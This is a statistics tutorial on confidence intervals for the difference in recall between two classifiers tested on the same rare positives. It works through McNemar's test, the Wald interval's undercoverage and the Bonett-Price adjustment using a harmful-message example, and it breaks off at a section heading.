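# Confidence intervals for the gap between two classifiers tested on the same items when positives are rare

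## What is being compared when two classifiers are tested on the same items?

A binary classifier is a program or procedure that puts each item into one of two classes, such as a spam filter or a medical test that comes back positive or negative. People usually compare two classifiers by running both on the same test set, a collection of correctly labeled items, and comparing their scores. The difference between the scores is only an estimate, since another test set from the same source would have given a somewhat different one. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this variation. When the class that matters is rare, even a large test set may contain very little evidence about the difference, so the interval needs more care than usual.

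Suppose human reviewers have labelled 2,000 messages on a platform, 40 as harmful (the positives) and 1,960 as harmless. Two classifiers, A and B, each classify all 2,000. A flags 34 of the harmful messages and B flags 29.

Recall is the share of truly positive items that a classifier flags, so A's recall is 34/40, or 85%, and B's is 29/40, or 72.5%. Medical papers call this sensitivity, and much of the relevant statistics comes from medicine, where comparing two diagnostic tests on the same patients is the same problem. Accuracy is the share of all items that a classifier labels correctly. It is a poor measure of how well a classifier finds harmful messages, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 98%.

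### The table of joint outcomes

Both classifiers saw the same messages, so each harmful message yields a pair of outcomes, one for A and one for B. Results of this kind are paired data. Four pairs are possible, and a two-by-two table counts them:

| | B flags it | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags it | a = 28 | b = 6 | 34 |
| A misses it | c = 1 | d = 5 | 6 |
| Total | 29 | 11 | n = 40 |

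A's recall is (a + b)/n and B's is (a + c)/n. Subtracting one from the other gives

(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n = (6 − 1)/40 = 0.125,

or 12.5 percentage points. This is the estimate of the gap, the gap itself being A's true recall minus B's. The a has cancelled and d was never there. Only b and c, the discordant counts, are left in the numerator, and the 33 messages on which the classifiers agree matter only through n.

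Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, calls the discordant pairs informative and the others uninformative. He also points out that how the agreements split between a and d does not affect the gap. If the 28 and the 5 were swapped, so that both classifiers caught five messages and both missed 28, the recalls would fall to 27.5% and 15%, but the gap would still be 12.5 points.

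Source papers label the cells differently, so anyone consulting them should check the letters first. Newcombe uses e, f, g and h, which are unlikely to be confused with the letters above, but some papers use the same letters with different meanings. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), b counts the items that the first method gets wrong and the second gets right, which is c in the table above. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses the same four letters but gives the first test a rate of (a + c)/n, so the difference has the opposite sign. ratesci's *Paired contrasts*, a guide to an R package for such intervals, has the same layout as the table here. Mixing up b and c doesn't change the width of an interval, but it makes the wrong classifier look better.

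### From 2,000 messages to seven

Recall is calculated only from the harmful messages, so the sample size for recall is 40. If the platform labeled another 10,000 harmless messages, neither classifier's recall nor the uncertainty about it would change.

When positives are rare, a study needs many more items to estimate recall precisely. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives the example of a tool that looks for fractures on X-rays. If a fifth of the patients have a fracture, estimating a recall of about 90% to within 5 points either way takes 692 patients, and only the 138 or so with fractures count toward the estimate. If 2% had a fracture, as 2% of the messages are harmful, the same calculation would require roughly 6,900 patients to estimate the recall of a single classifier.

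The gap between two classifiers comes from an even smaller number of messages, the b + c = 7 that only one classifier caught. A alone caught six and B alone caught one, so A's lead is (6 − 1)/40, or 12.5 points. If B had caught one of those six and A had missed it, the estimate would have been (5 − 2)/40, or 7.5 points.

Small discordant totals occur in practice. *Lost in the Request* (2026) compared answers to the same questions under baseline and altered conditions, in 114 comparisons on an email benchmark. The median of b + c was 18, and in 20 of the comparisons it was below 10. Discordant totals in medical data can be much larger. Roldán-Nofuentes (2020), in *Compbdt*, reanalyses a study of 871 people, of whom 608 had coronary artery disease. Among those 608, only the exercise test detected the disease in 29 people and only a history of chest pain detected it in 81, so the two tests disagreed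 on 110 people with the disease.

### What pairing buys

Suppose A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scored 60% on last year's. B may be better, or last year's questions may have been easier. If both had sat the same exam, the second explanation would be gone and the same ten points would count for more. The illustration is from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, and the algebra behind it is the variance of a difference between two correlated quantities:

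Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

A and B are the two classifiers' scores on one harmful message, 1 if the classifier catches it and 0 if it misses. Each score has variance p(1 − p), where p is that classifier's recall. The variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 for A and 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.1994 for B.

An analyst who treated the two recalls as independent would stop at the sum, 0.3269. Dividing by 40 and taking the square root gives a standard error (the typical distance between estimate and truth) of 9.0 points. But the scores are not independent. A blatant threat is easy for both classifiers and a coded one is hard for both. The covariance is the share of messages that both catch, minus the share that both would catch if they were unrelated: 0.70 − 0.85 × 0.725 = 0.0838. Taking away twice that leaves 0.1594, and the standard error drops to 6.3 points. The discordant counts give the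 same variance more directly:

(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² = 7/40 − (5/40)² = 0.1594.

Pairing removed about half the variance. To reach 6.3 points with two separate sets of messages, the platform would need about 82 harmful messages in each.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the reduction in variance from a paired analysis "free" because it requires only a different formula and no new data. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, make the same point about recall with rare positives. In their drug-screening dataset, 85 compounds (2.65% of the total) are active. These 85 are the trials for every ranking algorithm, and ignoring the correlation between two algorithms makes standard errors needlessly large.

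The amount by which pairing reduces the variance differs between datasets. Wang measured more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the paired variance is about as large as the variance of one model alone, while the unpaired variance is the sum of both models' variances. The running example fits this rule, since its paired variance of 0.159 lies between the single-classifier variances of 0.1275 and 0.1994. The two tests in the coronary data have less in common, and the counts in Roldán-Nofuentes's table imply that pairing reduces the variance by only about 23%.

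None of this can be recovered from the two recalls. A difference of two averages, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, does not depend on which result belongs with which. Its precision does. Recalls of 34/40 and 29/40 are compatible with anything from five discordant messages to seventeen:

| | a | b | c | d | Gap, points | Standard error, points |
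|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible overlap | 29 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 12.5 | 5.2 |
| Running example | 28 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Least possible overlap | 23 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 12.5 | 10.1 |

In the last row, the classifiers tend to catch different messages, so the covariance is negative and the paired standard error is larger than the 9.0 points that independence would give. This is probably rare for two models built to do the same job, but when it happens, the paired standard error is still the right one to use and the independent one is too small.

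### The McNemar test

The oldest tool for this kind of paired data is a test of whether any gap exists. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published it in 1947 in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*.

If A and B had the same true recall, a message that separates them would be as likely to fall to A as to B. The seven discordant messages would then behave like seven tosses of a fair coin. For b + c tosses, the number of heads minus the number of tails has mean zero and variance b + c, so dividing the observed difference by its standard deviation gives

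(b − c)/√(b + c) = 5/√7 = 1.89.

When b + c is large and the recalls are equal, this statistic follows a standard normal curve and falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. The value of 1.89 is just inside that range, so by the usual convention the test does not reject equal recall. The other two tables above have the same two recalls but give values of 2.24 and 1.21.

The concordant counts do not affect the test, even through their contribution to n. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a worked example with 20 items, in which one method alone is right on eight and the other alone on one. The test uses those nine items and ignores the other 11.

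The test also uses a slightly different variance from the one in the previous section, because it assumes the gap is zero and so drops the squared term (b − c)²/n². That assumption is reasonable for testing whether the gap is zero, but less so for estimating how large it is, which is presumably what the platform wants to know before it switches classifiers.

### What the 95% refers to

Miller suggests thinking of test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. For the platform, that population is all the harmful messages it might receive. The true gap is the difference between the share of those messages that A would catch and the share that B would catch.

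The estimated gap would vary if we tested the same two classifiers on new sets of forty harmful messages. If the population matched the sample exactly, with A alone catching 15% of harmful messages and B alone 2.5%, about two in three of these sets would give an estimate from 7.5 to 17.5 points, and about three in a hundred would show no lead for A.

Each redraw also produces a confidence interval, computed by the analyst's chosen method. The method's coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the true gap. Its nominal level is the share that are supposed to contain it, by convention 95%. If only 9,000 of 10,000 intervals labeled "95%" contain the true gap, the method's coverage is 90%. Coverage below the nominal level is called undercoverage.

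The redraws hold the number of positives at 40, but a fresh draw of 2,000 messages at a 2% harmful rate would typically contain between 28 and 52. Analysts of recall normally treat the observed number of positives as fixed, as *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* does with the sizes of its diseased and non-diseased groups. They do so because the number of positives affects how much one can learn about the gap but is not itself evidence about which classifier is better.

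Coverage is a property of the method, not of any single interval. Once the analyst has calculated the limits from the forty messages, the true gap either lies between them or doesn't. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common fallacy the belief that the gap has a 95% chance of lying there. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of statistical results in every group, including people who teach statistical methods.

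Under the formal definition, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman in the 1930s and is restated in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, a method's intervals must contain the true value at the promised frequency, whatever that value is. A method might do well when the true gap is 12 points and badly when it is 60. One can check this without collecting any data by choosing the true rates, listing every table that could arise, and adding up the probabilities of those whose interval contains the gap. Newcombe ran this kind of check on existing methods. The most familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a large-sample approximation that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against for small benchmarks, and its coverage often falls well below 95% when the classifiers differ on only a few items.

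## Why does the Wald interval miss the true gap too often?

A Wald interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The standard error depends on the classifiers' true rates, which are unknown, so analysts use the observed rates instead. This does little harm when the sample has many relevant items. For the gap between A and B, the relevant items are the discordant ones, and the platform has only seven.

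### Deriving the interval

Give every harmful message a score D, equal to 1 if only A catches it, −1 if only B does, and 0 if the classifiers agree. Let u be the share of all harmful messages in the population that only A would catch, and v the share that only B would catch. The average of D is then u − v, which is the true gap. The square of D is 1 for a discordant message and 0 for any other, so its average is u + v. A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average:

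Var(D) = u + v − (u − v)².

The estimated gap, (b − c)/n, is the mean of n such scores. Under the standard (multinomial) model, each message falls independently into one of the four cells of the table, and the variance of the mean is Var(D)/n. Replacing u with b/n and v with c/n and taking the square root gives the standard error

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

and the 95% Wald interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

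Newcombe writes the standard error in an equivalent form that uses all four counts, √(((a + d)(b + c) + 4bc)/n³).

For the platform, the standard error is the 6.3 points found earlier, so the interval is 12.5 ± 12.4, or 0.1 to 24.9 points. The interval narrowly excludes zero, so an analyst relying on it would report that A has the higher recall.

### Two verdicts from one table

The McNemar statistic for the same table is 1.89, too small to reject equal recall. Dividing the estimated gap by its Wald standard error gives 1.98, which is large enough to reject it.

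The two calculations share a numerator, b − c = 5. The McNemar test drops the squared term and divides by √7, while the Wald calculation subtracts (b − c)²/n = 0.625 first and divides by √6.375. In points, the standard errors are 6.6 and 6.3. If M is the McNemar statistic and W the Wald one, then

W² = M² / (1 − M²/n).

W is therefore at least as large as M, so the Wald interval can exclude zero when the McNemar test fails to reject, but the reverse cannot happen. The difference between W and M shrinks as n grows. If the platform had found 11 more harmful messages and the classifiers had agreed on all of them, the Wald interval would have barely included zero.

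Neither the Wald nor the McNemar calculation is trustworthy with seven items, because both rely on the normal curve. They give p-values of 0.048 and 0.059, respectively, but if each item were equally likely to favor either classifier, the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as six to one would be 0.125.

Two tests of the same gap can disagree about significance when their p-values are near 0.05, even with plenty of data. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) describes two language models that differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark with 10,042 questions. The normal-approximation version of the McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact binomial version gives 0.054, although the figures imply about 550 discordant questions. Such a disagreement is therefore weak evidence against an interval method. Coverage is a better guide, and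 the Wald interval's coverage is too low when there are few discordant items, for several connected reasons.

### What goes wrong when few items separate the classifiers

Suppose A and B had agreed on all 40 harmful messages. Then b and c would both be zero, as would the estimated gap and its standard error, so the interval would run from zero to zero. Taken literally, that interval means the two recalls are exactly equal. But if A alone would catch 7% of all harmful messages and B alone would catch none, about one in 18 samples of 40 would still contain no discordant message. A 99% interval has the same problem, because it multiplies the same zero standard error by 2.58 instead of 1.96.

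The Wald interval can also have zero width at the other extreme. In one of Newcombe's examples, all 30 pairs are discordant in the same direction, and both limits are 100 points. In another, 98 of 100 pairs favour one side and the other two agree, and the interval runs from 95.3 to 100.7 points, past the largest possible gap. Two classifiers built for the same job will rarely disagree that much, so the platform's main concern is a zero-width interval at zero.

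The standard error also changes with the estimate. Suppose A is B with a rule added, so that A flags everything B flags plus any message on a list of known threats. B then never catches a message that A misses, so c is always zero and the standard error is close to √b/n. Suppose also that the test set is large and that, on average, 10 of its messages are caught only by A. One sample might contain five such messages. Counted in messages, its interval is 5 ± 4.4, which stops at 9.4 and misses the true value of 10. Another sample might contain 15, and its interval of 15 ± 7.6 contains 10. Both estimates are off by five, but the low one has the shorter interval.

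The Wald interval also misses because it is symmetric, whereas small counts have a long tail to the right, so the interval should extend further above the estimate than below it. If the sample contains one message that only A catches, the interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96 messages. The part below zero is wasted, because B cannot outperform A. The interval excludes a true expectation of four, although when four such messages are expected, a sample contains one or none about 9% of the time.

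The Wald interval can also exclude zero on very little evidence. If only four messages are discordant and A caught all four, the interval runs from 0.7 to 19.3 points with 40 harmful messages, and its lower limit is still above zero with 40,000. Yet if the recalls were equal, four discordant messages would all favor the same classifier one time in eight. The normal-curve version of the McNemar test has the same weakness, since its statistic here is 4/√4 = 2.00, just above the 1.96 cutoff.

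A smaller fault is that the estimated variance is, on average, only 1 − 1/n times the true variance. Mohammed (2026), in *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval*, points out this bias for two independent samples of equal size and finds that the Wald interval's coverage in that setting is below the nominal level almost everywhere. The same factor applies to paired data. With 40 messages, it makes the standard error about 1.3% too small. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance, but it doesn't help when a sample has no discordant messages, because the estimated variance is then zero with either divisor.

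Suppose the population matches the sample in the running example, so that A alone catches 15% of harmful messages and B alone catches 2.5%. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible 40-message tables whose Wald intervals contain the true gap gives a coverage of about 93%, moderately below the nominal 95%. When the interval misses, it usually understates how far ahead A is. It lies entirely below the true gap in 5.7% of samples and entirely above it in 1.5%, whereas an ideal method would have 2.5% on each side.

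### Coverage when only A can win

The case where A is B with an extra rule is simple enough to work out by hand. When such messages are rare, b approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If λ of them are expected, the probability of seeing exactly k is

e^(−λ) λ^k / k!.

Counted in messages, the Wald interval is close to b ± 1.96√b, and it covers if it contains λ.

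Take λ = 1. A sample has no discordant message with probability e^(−1), or 36.8%, and its interval from zero to zero misses. Samples with one to five discordant messages give intervals that contain 1. With six, the interval starts at 1.2 and misses on the high side, but this or a larger count happens in only 0.06% of samples. Coverage is therefore 63.2%. The same steps give the other rows:

| Messages expected that only A catches | Counts whose interval contains the truth | Coverage | Interval too low | Interval too high |
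|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 4 | 39.3% | 60.7% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 2 to 8 | 79.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 3 to 11 | 87.0% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 6 to 18 | 92.6% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 13 to 30 | 94.8% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

When three discordant messages are expected, most misses come from samples with exactly one, whose interval ends at 2.96, just below the true value of 3. Zero-width intervals account for only 5 percentage points of the 20% miss rate. When ten are expected, zero-width intervals almost never occur, and the remaining misses come from intervals that have a positive width but are too short.

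Coverage rises unevenly between the rows. It is 94% when 2.9 messages are expected but drops to 80% when three are expected, because the interval that stops at 2.96 no longer contains the true value. Counts are whole numbers, so the entire probability of a count is added to or removed from the coverage at once. Newcombe says this discreteness is why no method can match its nominal level exactly. A single good result for the Wald interval may therefore be luck.

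Once the expected number of discordant items is fixed, the number of positives barely affects coverage, so it isn't in the table. When one harmful message is expected to separate the classifiers, the exact coverage is 63.6% with 40 harmful messages and 63.2% with 100,000. Extra positives help only by adding discordant items. If the added rule catches 2.5% of harmful messages, going from 40 to 400 of them raises the expected count from one to ten, and coverage rises to about 93%. If the rule catches one in 100,000 harmful messages, a test set with 100,000 of them still has an expected count of one, which is the second row of the table.

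An analyst sees only the observed counts, and a small b + c could have come from a range of expected values. Still, counts low enough to matter occur in practice, as in the email benchmark described earlier.

### Why a check with equal classifiers finds nothing wrong

A natural way to test an interval method is to simulate two classifiers with equal recall and count how often the interval wrongly excludes zero. The Wald interval does well on this check, even in conditions where it is at its worst otherwise. The table below gives its coverage when the positives are many and the discordant items few:

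| Discordant items expected | Coverage if the recalls are equal | Coverage if only A ever wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 63.2% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 92.6% |

A sample with no discordant items gives a Wald interval from zero to zero. When the recalls are equal, the true gap is zero, so this interval contains it and the sample counts as a success, even though it provides no information about the gap. When one discordant item is expected, 36.8% of samples have none.

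If A instead has a real advantage of a thousandth of a point, the data hardly change, but all those zero-width intervals now miss the true gap, and coverage falls from 99.8% to 63.0%. A miss that small would not matter, but a sample with no discordant messages gives the same interval when the true gap is 2.5 points, as it would be if one in 40 harmful messages were caught only by A. Such samples would then occur about a third of the time, and the platform would read the interval as proof that the classifiers are equally good.

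Published checks often focus on equally accurate models because they evaluate significance tests, where the main concern is the false-alarm rate. Kotawala simulated five tests for paired results, including McNemar's, on sets of 500 questions. When the two models were equal, every test's rejection rate was within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. Even at the highest accuracy considered (90%) and the highest correlation between the underlying normal variables (0.8), two models would differ on about 44 of the 500 questions, so discordant items were not especially scarce. The result supports using these tests to detect a gap on similar benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about whether a Wald interval contains a nonzero gap when the models differ on only five questions.

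### Newcombe's calculations

Newcombe published the best-known evaluation of the Wald interval for paired data in 1998. He compared ten methods, several of them his own, on 9,100 randomly drawn sets of true probabilities, 100 for each n from 10 to 100.

He drew the correlation between the two classifications uniformly from 0 to 1, excluding negative values to keep the conditions realistic for paired data. He also drew the share of discordant pairs favouring the first classification uniformly from one half to one. The resulting sets had a median gap of 6.8 points and a median discordance rate of 19.1%. He then calculated the Wald interval's coverage exactly for each set, so the figures contain no simulation noise.

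The Wald interval's coverage averaged 85.4% and ranged from 0.06% to 95.7%, which is barely above the nominal level. On average, the interval lay entirely below the true gap in 12.6% of samples and entirely above it in about 2%, the same imbalance as in the running example. Even for n between 50 and 100, mean coverage was under 90%.

The minimum coverage occurs when discordant pairs are so rare that almost every sample has none, and nearly every interval therefore runs from zero to zero. For that to happen in 99.94% of samples, the true gap must be smaller than a hundredth of a point, so the intervals miss it by too little to mislead anyone in practice.

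The mean is more informative, and most of its shortfall comes from zero-width intervals, which made up 9.5% of all samples. Every true gap in the evaluation was greater than zero, so all of these intervals missed, accounting for about two thirds of the misses. About 94% of the remaining intervals contained the true gap, but the Wald interval can still be unreliable when b + c is above zero. The 94% averages over conditions where almost all such intervals contain the true gap, as in the row for one expected message above, and conditions where many miss it, as in the row for three.

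Newcombe repeated the calculation for two other nominal levels. Mean coverage was 80.9% for 90% intervals and 89.2% for 99% intervals, so an analyst who switched to 99% for safety would still have had mean coverage below 90%.

The averages are more relevant to applications that resemble the random draws. The Wald interval would contain the true gap more than 85.4% of the time for a platform whose classifiers disagree on a fifth of 100 harmful messages, and less often for one comparing two near-identical versions of the same classifier. Newcombe conceded that his smaller samples were too small to detect gaps of the size he had drawn.

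Newcombe also did calculations for large samples, drawing 1,000 further sets of probabilities with n between 1,000 and 100,000 but only 0.5 to 50 discordant pairs expected. The results were broadly similar to those for small n. The Wald interval's minimum coverage was 39.6%, close to the 39.3% that the Poisson calculation gives when 0.5 discordant pairs are expected, all on A's side. Of his results, these are the closest to the case of a very large test set on which two models almost always agree.

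### The same standard error in language-model evaluation

The Wald interval came back into use with the testing of large language models. In a 2024 guide written at the AI company Anthropic, Miller advises researchers to take the difference between two models' scores on each question, compute the standard error of the mean difference, and extend the interval 1.96 standard errors to either side of that mean. When every answer is scored right or wrong, this is the Wald interval with n − 1 in place of n inside the standard error.

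For the platform, Miller's formula gives an interval from −0.03 to 25.03 points, which just includes zero, whereas the Wald interval started at 0.1. Dividing by 39 instead of 40 is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion about A's lead, which suggests that the conclusion was weakly supported to begin with.

Miller justifies the formula with the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal curve. He asks for scores with finite variance and a large number of questions, but sets no minimum for the number of questions on which the models differ. He does suggest that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions, but his reason is the chance of detecting a gap. In his worked example, 969 questions are enough to detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time. A thousand of the platform's messages would contain about 20 harmful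 ones.

The discordant count is small in Miller's example, where two fictional models are tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. Their scores differ by 3.1 percentage points with a standard error of 2.1, which implies that one model is right and the other wrong on only about a dozen questions. The table above suggests that coverage would then be somewhat below 95%.

Later work has both adopted and questioned the formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* supports its warning with simulations in which the paired interval missed the true gap too often on small question sets. Wang uses the formula but divides by n, which gives exactly the Wald standard error, and considers the normal approximation adequate for more than 100 questions.

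That threshold is reasonable for many of the pairs Wang studied. By the previous section's rule of thumb, two models with about 50% accuracy would have a paired variance near 0.25, so 100 questions would yield about 25 discordant ones. The threshold fails for models that rarely differ. If the expected number of discordant questions is one, and only one of the models can be right on such questions, coverage is 63% whether the test has 101 questions or 10,000.

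Kotawala also says that Miller's formula for the required number of questions treats the two models' results as unpaired. This seems mistaken, because Miller states that he assumes a paired analysis, and his formula subtracts twice the covariance between the models' scores. Both formulas use the Wald standard error, so both still have the problem of few discordant items.

Some software now uses other defaults. For right-or-wrong scores, evalstats, a 2026 Python package on PyPI, runs the McNemar test and a Bayesian comparison that its developers adopted after running their own simulations.

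## What does adding one to each discordant count do?

The Wald interval performs worst when b and c are small. In *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, Bonett and Price (2012) proposed computing it as if the sample contained two more items, one that only A got right and one that only B got right.

### The procedure

1. Replace b with b + 1, c with c + 1 and n with n + 2.
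2. Put the new numbers into the Wald formula.
3. If a limit falls below −1 or above +1, cut it back to that value, since no gap can be larger than 100 points.

Written out, the 95% interval before any cutting is

(b − c)/(n + 2) ± 1.96 √(b + c + 2 − (b − c)²/(n + 2)) / (n + 2).

For the platform, the discordant counts change from 6 and 1 out of 40 to 7 and 2 out of 42. The center is 5/42, or 11.9 points, and the standard error is √(9 − 25/42)/42, or 6.9 points. The interval is 11.9 ± 13.5 points, or −1.6 to 25.4 points. Unlike the Wald interval, it includes zero, which agrees with the McNemar test.

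Step 3 rarely matters for two classifiers built for the same job. It does matter in Newcombe's example of 30 pairs that are all discordant in the same direction. The Wald interval for that example has zero width at 100 points. Without step 3, the adjusted interval would run from 81.7 to 105.8 points, and step 3 lowers the upper limit to 100.

The adjustment applies only to the interval. The reported gap is still (b − c)/n, or 12.5 points. *The Wald confidence interval for the difference between paired probabilities* (2024), a function in the R package contingencytables, follows this convention. Some other software prints the center of the adjusted interval, which would be 11.9 points here, so two programs can show different estimates for the same table.

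Anyone who copies the formula from a secondary source should test it on a known case. PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a guide for users of the SAS statistics program, has an example with 46 patients, of whom 15 responded only to the active drug, 6 only to the placebo and 20 to both. Its description of the adjustment has a misprint that puts the 20 where the 6 belongs. The center is 9/48, or 18.8 points in favor of the drug, with the correct counts, but would be 10.4 points in favor of the placebo with the misprint.

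### A wider interval with nearly the same center

Adding one to each discordant count changes the interval's center and width. The two added items cancel in b − c, so the center moves only because the divisor is n + 2 instead of n. This multiplies the center by n/(n + 2), which moves it toward zero by 0.6 points for the platform and by very little for a study with thousands of positives.

The change in width comes mainly from the extra 2 under the square root. Counted in messages, before dividing by n or n + 2, the platform's Wald interval is 5 ± 4.9 and its Bonett-Price interval is 5 ± 5.7. The Bonett-Price interval includes zero because its margin exceeds 5. Dividing by 42 instead of 40 shrinks both limits in proportion, so it cannot change the sign of either.

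With 40 harmful messages, the two methods compare as follows (all intervals in points):

| Only A catches | Only B catches | Wald interval | Bonett-Price interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | −6.6 to 6.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 to 19.3 | −1.5 to 20.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.3 to 22.7 | 0.1 to 23.7 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.1 to 24.9 | −1.6 to 25.4 |
| 11 | 6 | −7.3 to 32.3 | −8.1 to 31.9 |

The first row changes the most. Its Wald interval has zero width, while the adjusted 95% interval is 0 ± 1.96 × √2/42, or 6.6 points either way. A 99% interval would extend 8.7 points either way. With 400 harmful messages and no disagreements, the 95% interval would narrow to 0.7 points either way, so messages on which the classifiers agree still count as evidence that the gap is small.

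Adding one to each discordant count widens the interval less as the number of discordant items grows. If n is large, the Bonett-Price interval is about √((b + c + 2)/(b + c)) times as wide as the Wald interval. That makes it 41% wider with two discordant items, 13% wider with seven and 1% wider with 100. For the platform, it is 9% wider, because dividing by 42 instead of 40 offsets some of the increase. With few positives and much disagreement, the Bonett-Price interval can be narrower than the Wald interval. If each classifier had caught 15 messages that the other missed, out of 40 in total, the Bonett-Price margin would be 26.4 points and the Wald margin 26.8.

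Romano, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Interval Estimation for the Difference between Correlated Proportions*, also found in simulations that the adjustment's effect shrinks as the number of pairs grows. With 10 pairs, the average widths were 74 points for Wald and 79 for Bonett-Price. With 50 pairs they were 35 and 36, and with 100 pairs both were 25. The adjustment can still matter with 100 positives, however. The correlation between the two outcomes in these simulations was never above 0.4, so the larger samples probably had plenty of discordant pairs. Two versions of one classifier that differ on one harmful message in a thousand would need about 100,000 harmful messages for b + c to reach 100.

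### Coverage when the expected counts are small

When A is B with an extra rule, c is always zero, and the Wald interval's coverage was 63% with one expected discordant message, 80% with three and 93% with ten. We can calculate the Bonett-Price interval's coverage the same way. In messages, the interval is close to b ± 1.96√(b + 2) when there are many positives.

When the expected number of messages is three, 5.0% of samples contain none, and their interval ends at 2.77, just below the true value. Samples with one to nine messages give intervals that contain 3. The 0.1% of samples with ten or more give intervals that start above 3. Coverage is therefore 94.9%.

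| Messages expected that only A catches | Counts whose interval contains the truth | Coverage | Interval too low | Interval too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 6 | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1 to 9 | 94.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2 to 12 | 95.8% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 5 to 18 | 96.4% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 13 to 31 | 95.3% | 3.9% | 0.8% |

As with the Wald interval, coverage jumps between the rows. Just above 2.77, the intervals from samples with no discordant message begin to miss the true value, and coverage falls to 93.7%. The lowest values, about 93.1%, occur just above 4.4 and 5.9, the upper limits of the intervals for b = 1 and b = 2. So in this setting coverage is sometimes below the nominal level, but only slightly.

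Some of the near-perfect coverage in the first row is unavoidable, so it doesn't necessarily mean the interval is too wide. When one discordant message is expected, 36.8% of samples contain none, and a method gives the same interval for all of them. If that interval misses the true value, coverage can't exceed 63.2%. For any expected count below about 3.0, the chance of an empty sample is above 5%, so a method that misses the true value after empty samples can't reach 95% coverage.

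When only A can win, the Bonett-Price interval is rather short after a sample with no discordant messages. The gap is then a single proportion, and the standard exact interval, described in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998), has an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n) when no successes occur. With 40 messages that limit is 8.8 points, compared with 6.6 for Bonett-Price. If the true gap were just above 6.6 points, about 6.5% of samples would still have no discordant messages.

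Most of the misses are still on the low side, as they were for the Wald interval, because the adjustment doesn't extend the interval further above the estimate than below it. It moves the center slightly toward zero, so the platform's interval extends 14.1 points below the estimate of 12.5 and only 12.9 points above it. The adjustment helps by widening the interval enough that the long right tail of small counts causes fewer misses.

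For a population that matches the running example, the adjusted interval has a coverage of about 97%, calculated from the probabilities of all possible 40-message tables, compared with 93% for Wald. The adjusted interval lies entirely below the true gap in 2.5% of samples and entirely above it in 0.6%. It avoids undercoverage here but is slightly wider than it needs to be.

### How many one-sided wins it takes to exclude zero

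When all the discordant messages favor A, the Wald interval can exclude zero with four of them, but the Bonett-Price interval needs six once n reaches 49. With five and a large n, the margin is 1.96√7, or 5.2 messages, so the interval still includes zero. With six, the margin is 1.96√8, or 5.5 messages, so the interval excludes zero.

Six to nothing is also the smallest split that is significant at the 5% level in the exact McNemar test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the formula for the p-value, which is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, for six to nothing and 0.0625 for five to nothing.

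The Bonett-Price interval and the exact test also agree when B alone catches one or two messages, provided there are several hundred positives or more. For either method to find a difference, A alone must catch at least eight messages if B alone catches one, and at least ten if B alone catches two. The methods can disagree when B alone catches three. A split of 11 to 3 is enough for the Bonett-Price interval to exclude zero, but its exact p-value is 0.057.

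With fewer positives, the interval excludes zero more easily because its formula subtracts a larger squared term under the square root. The platform has only 40 positives, so a split of five to nothing would be enough, giving a lower limit of 0.1 points. Fagerland and colleagues discuss a real example, a study of 21 children examined before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven developed over-reactive airways and one recovered from them. The exact p-value is 0.070, but ocbe-uio's *The Wald confidence interval for the difference between paired probabilities*, the documentation page of the R function mentioned above, gives a Bonett-Price interval from −50.8 to −1.3 points, which excludes zero. If the study had included 35 more children whose condition didn't change, the interval would have included zero.

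This conflict is a reason to put little weight on a lower limit that is only just above zero. It does not show that the interval is wrong, since Fagerland and colleagues consider the exact test too conservative and advise against it.

### Where the added counts come from

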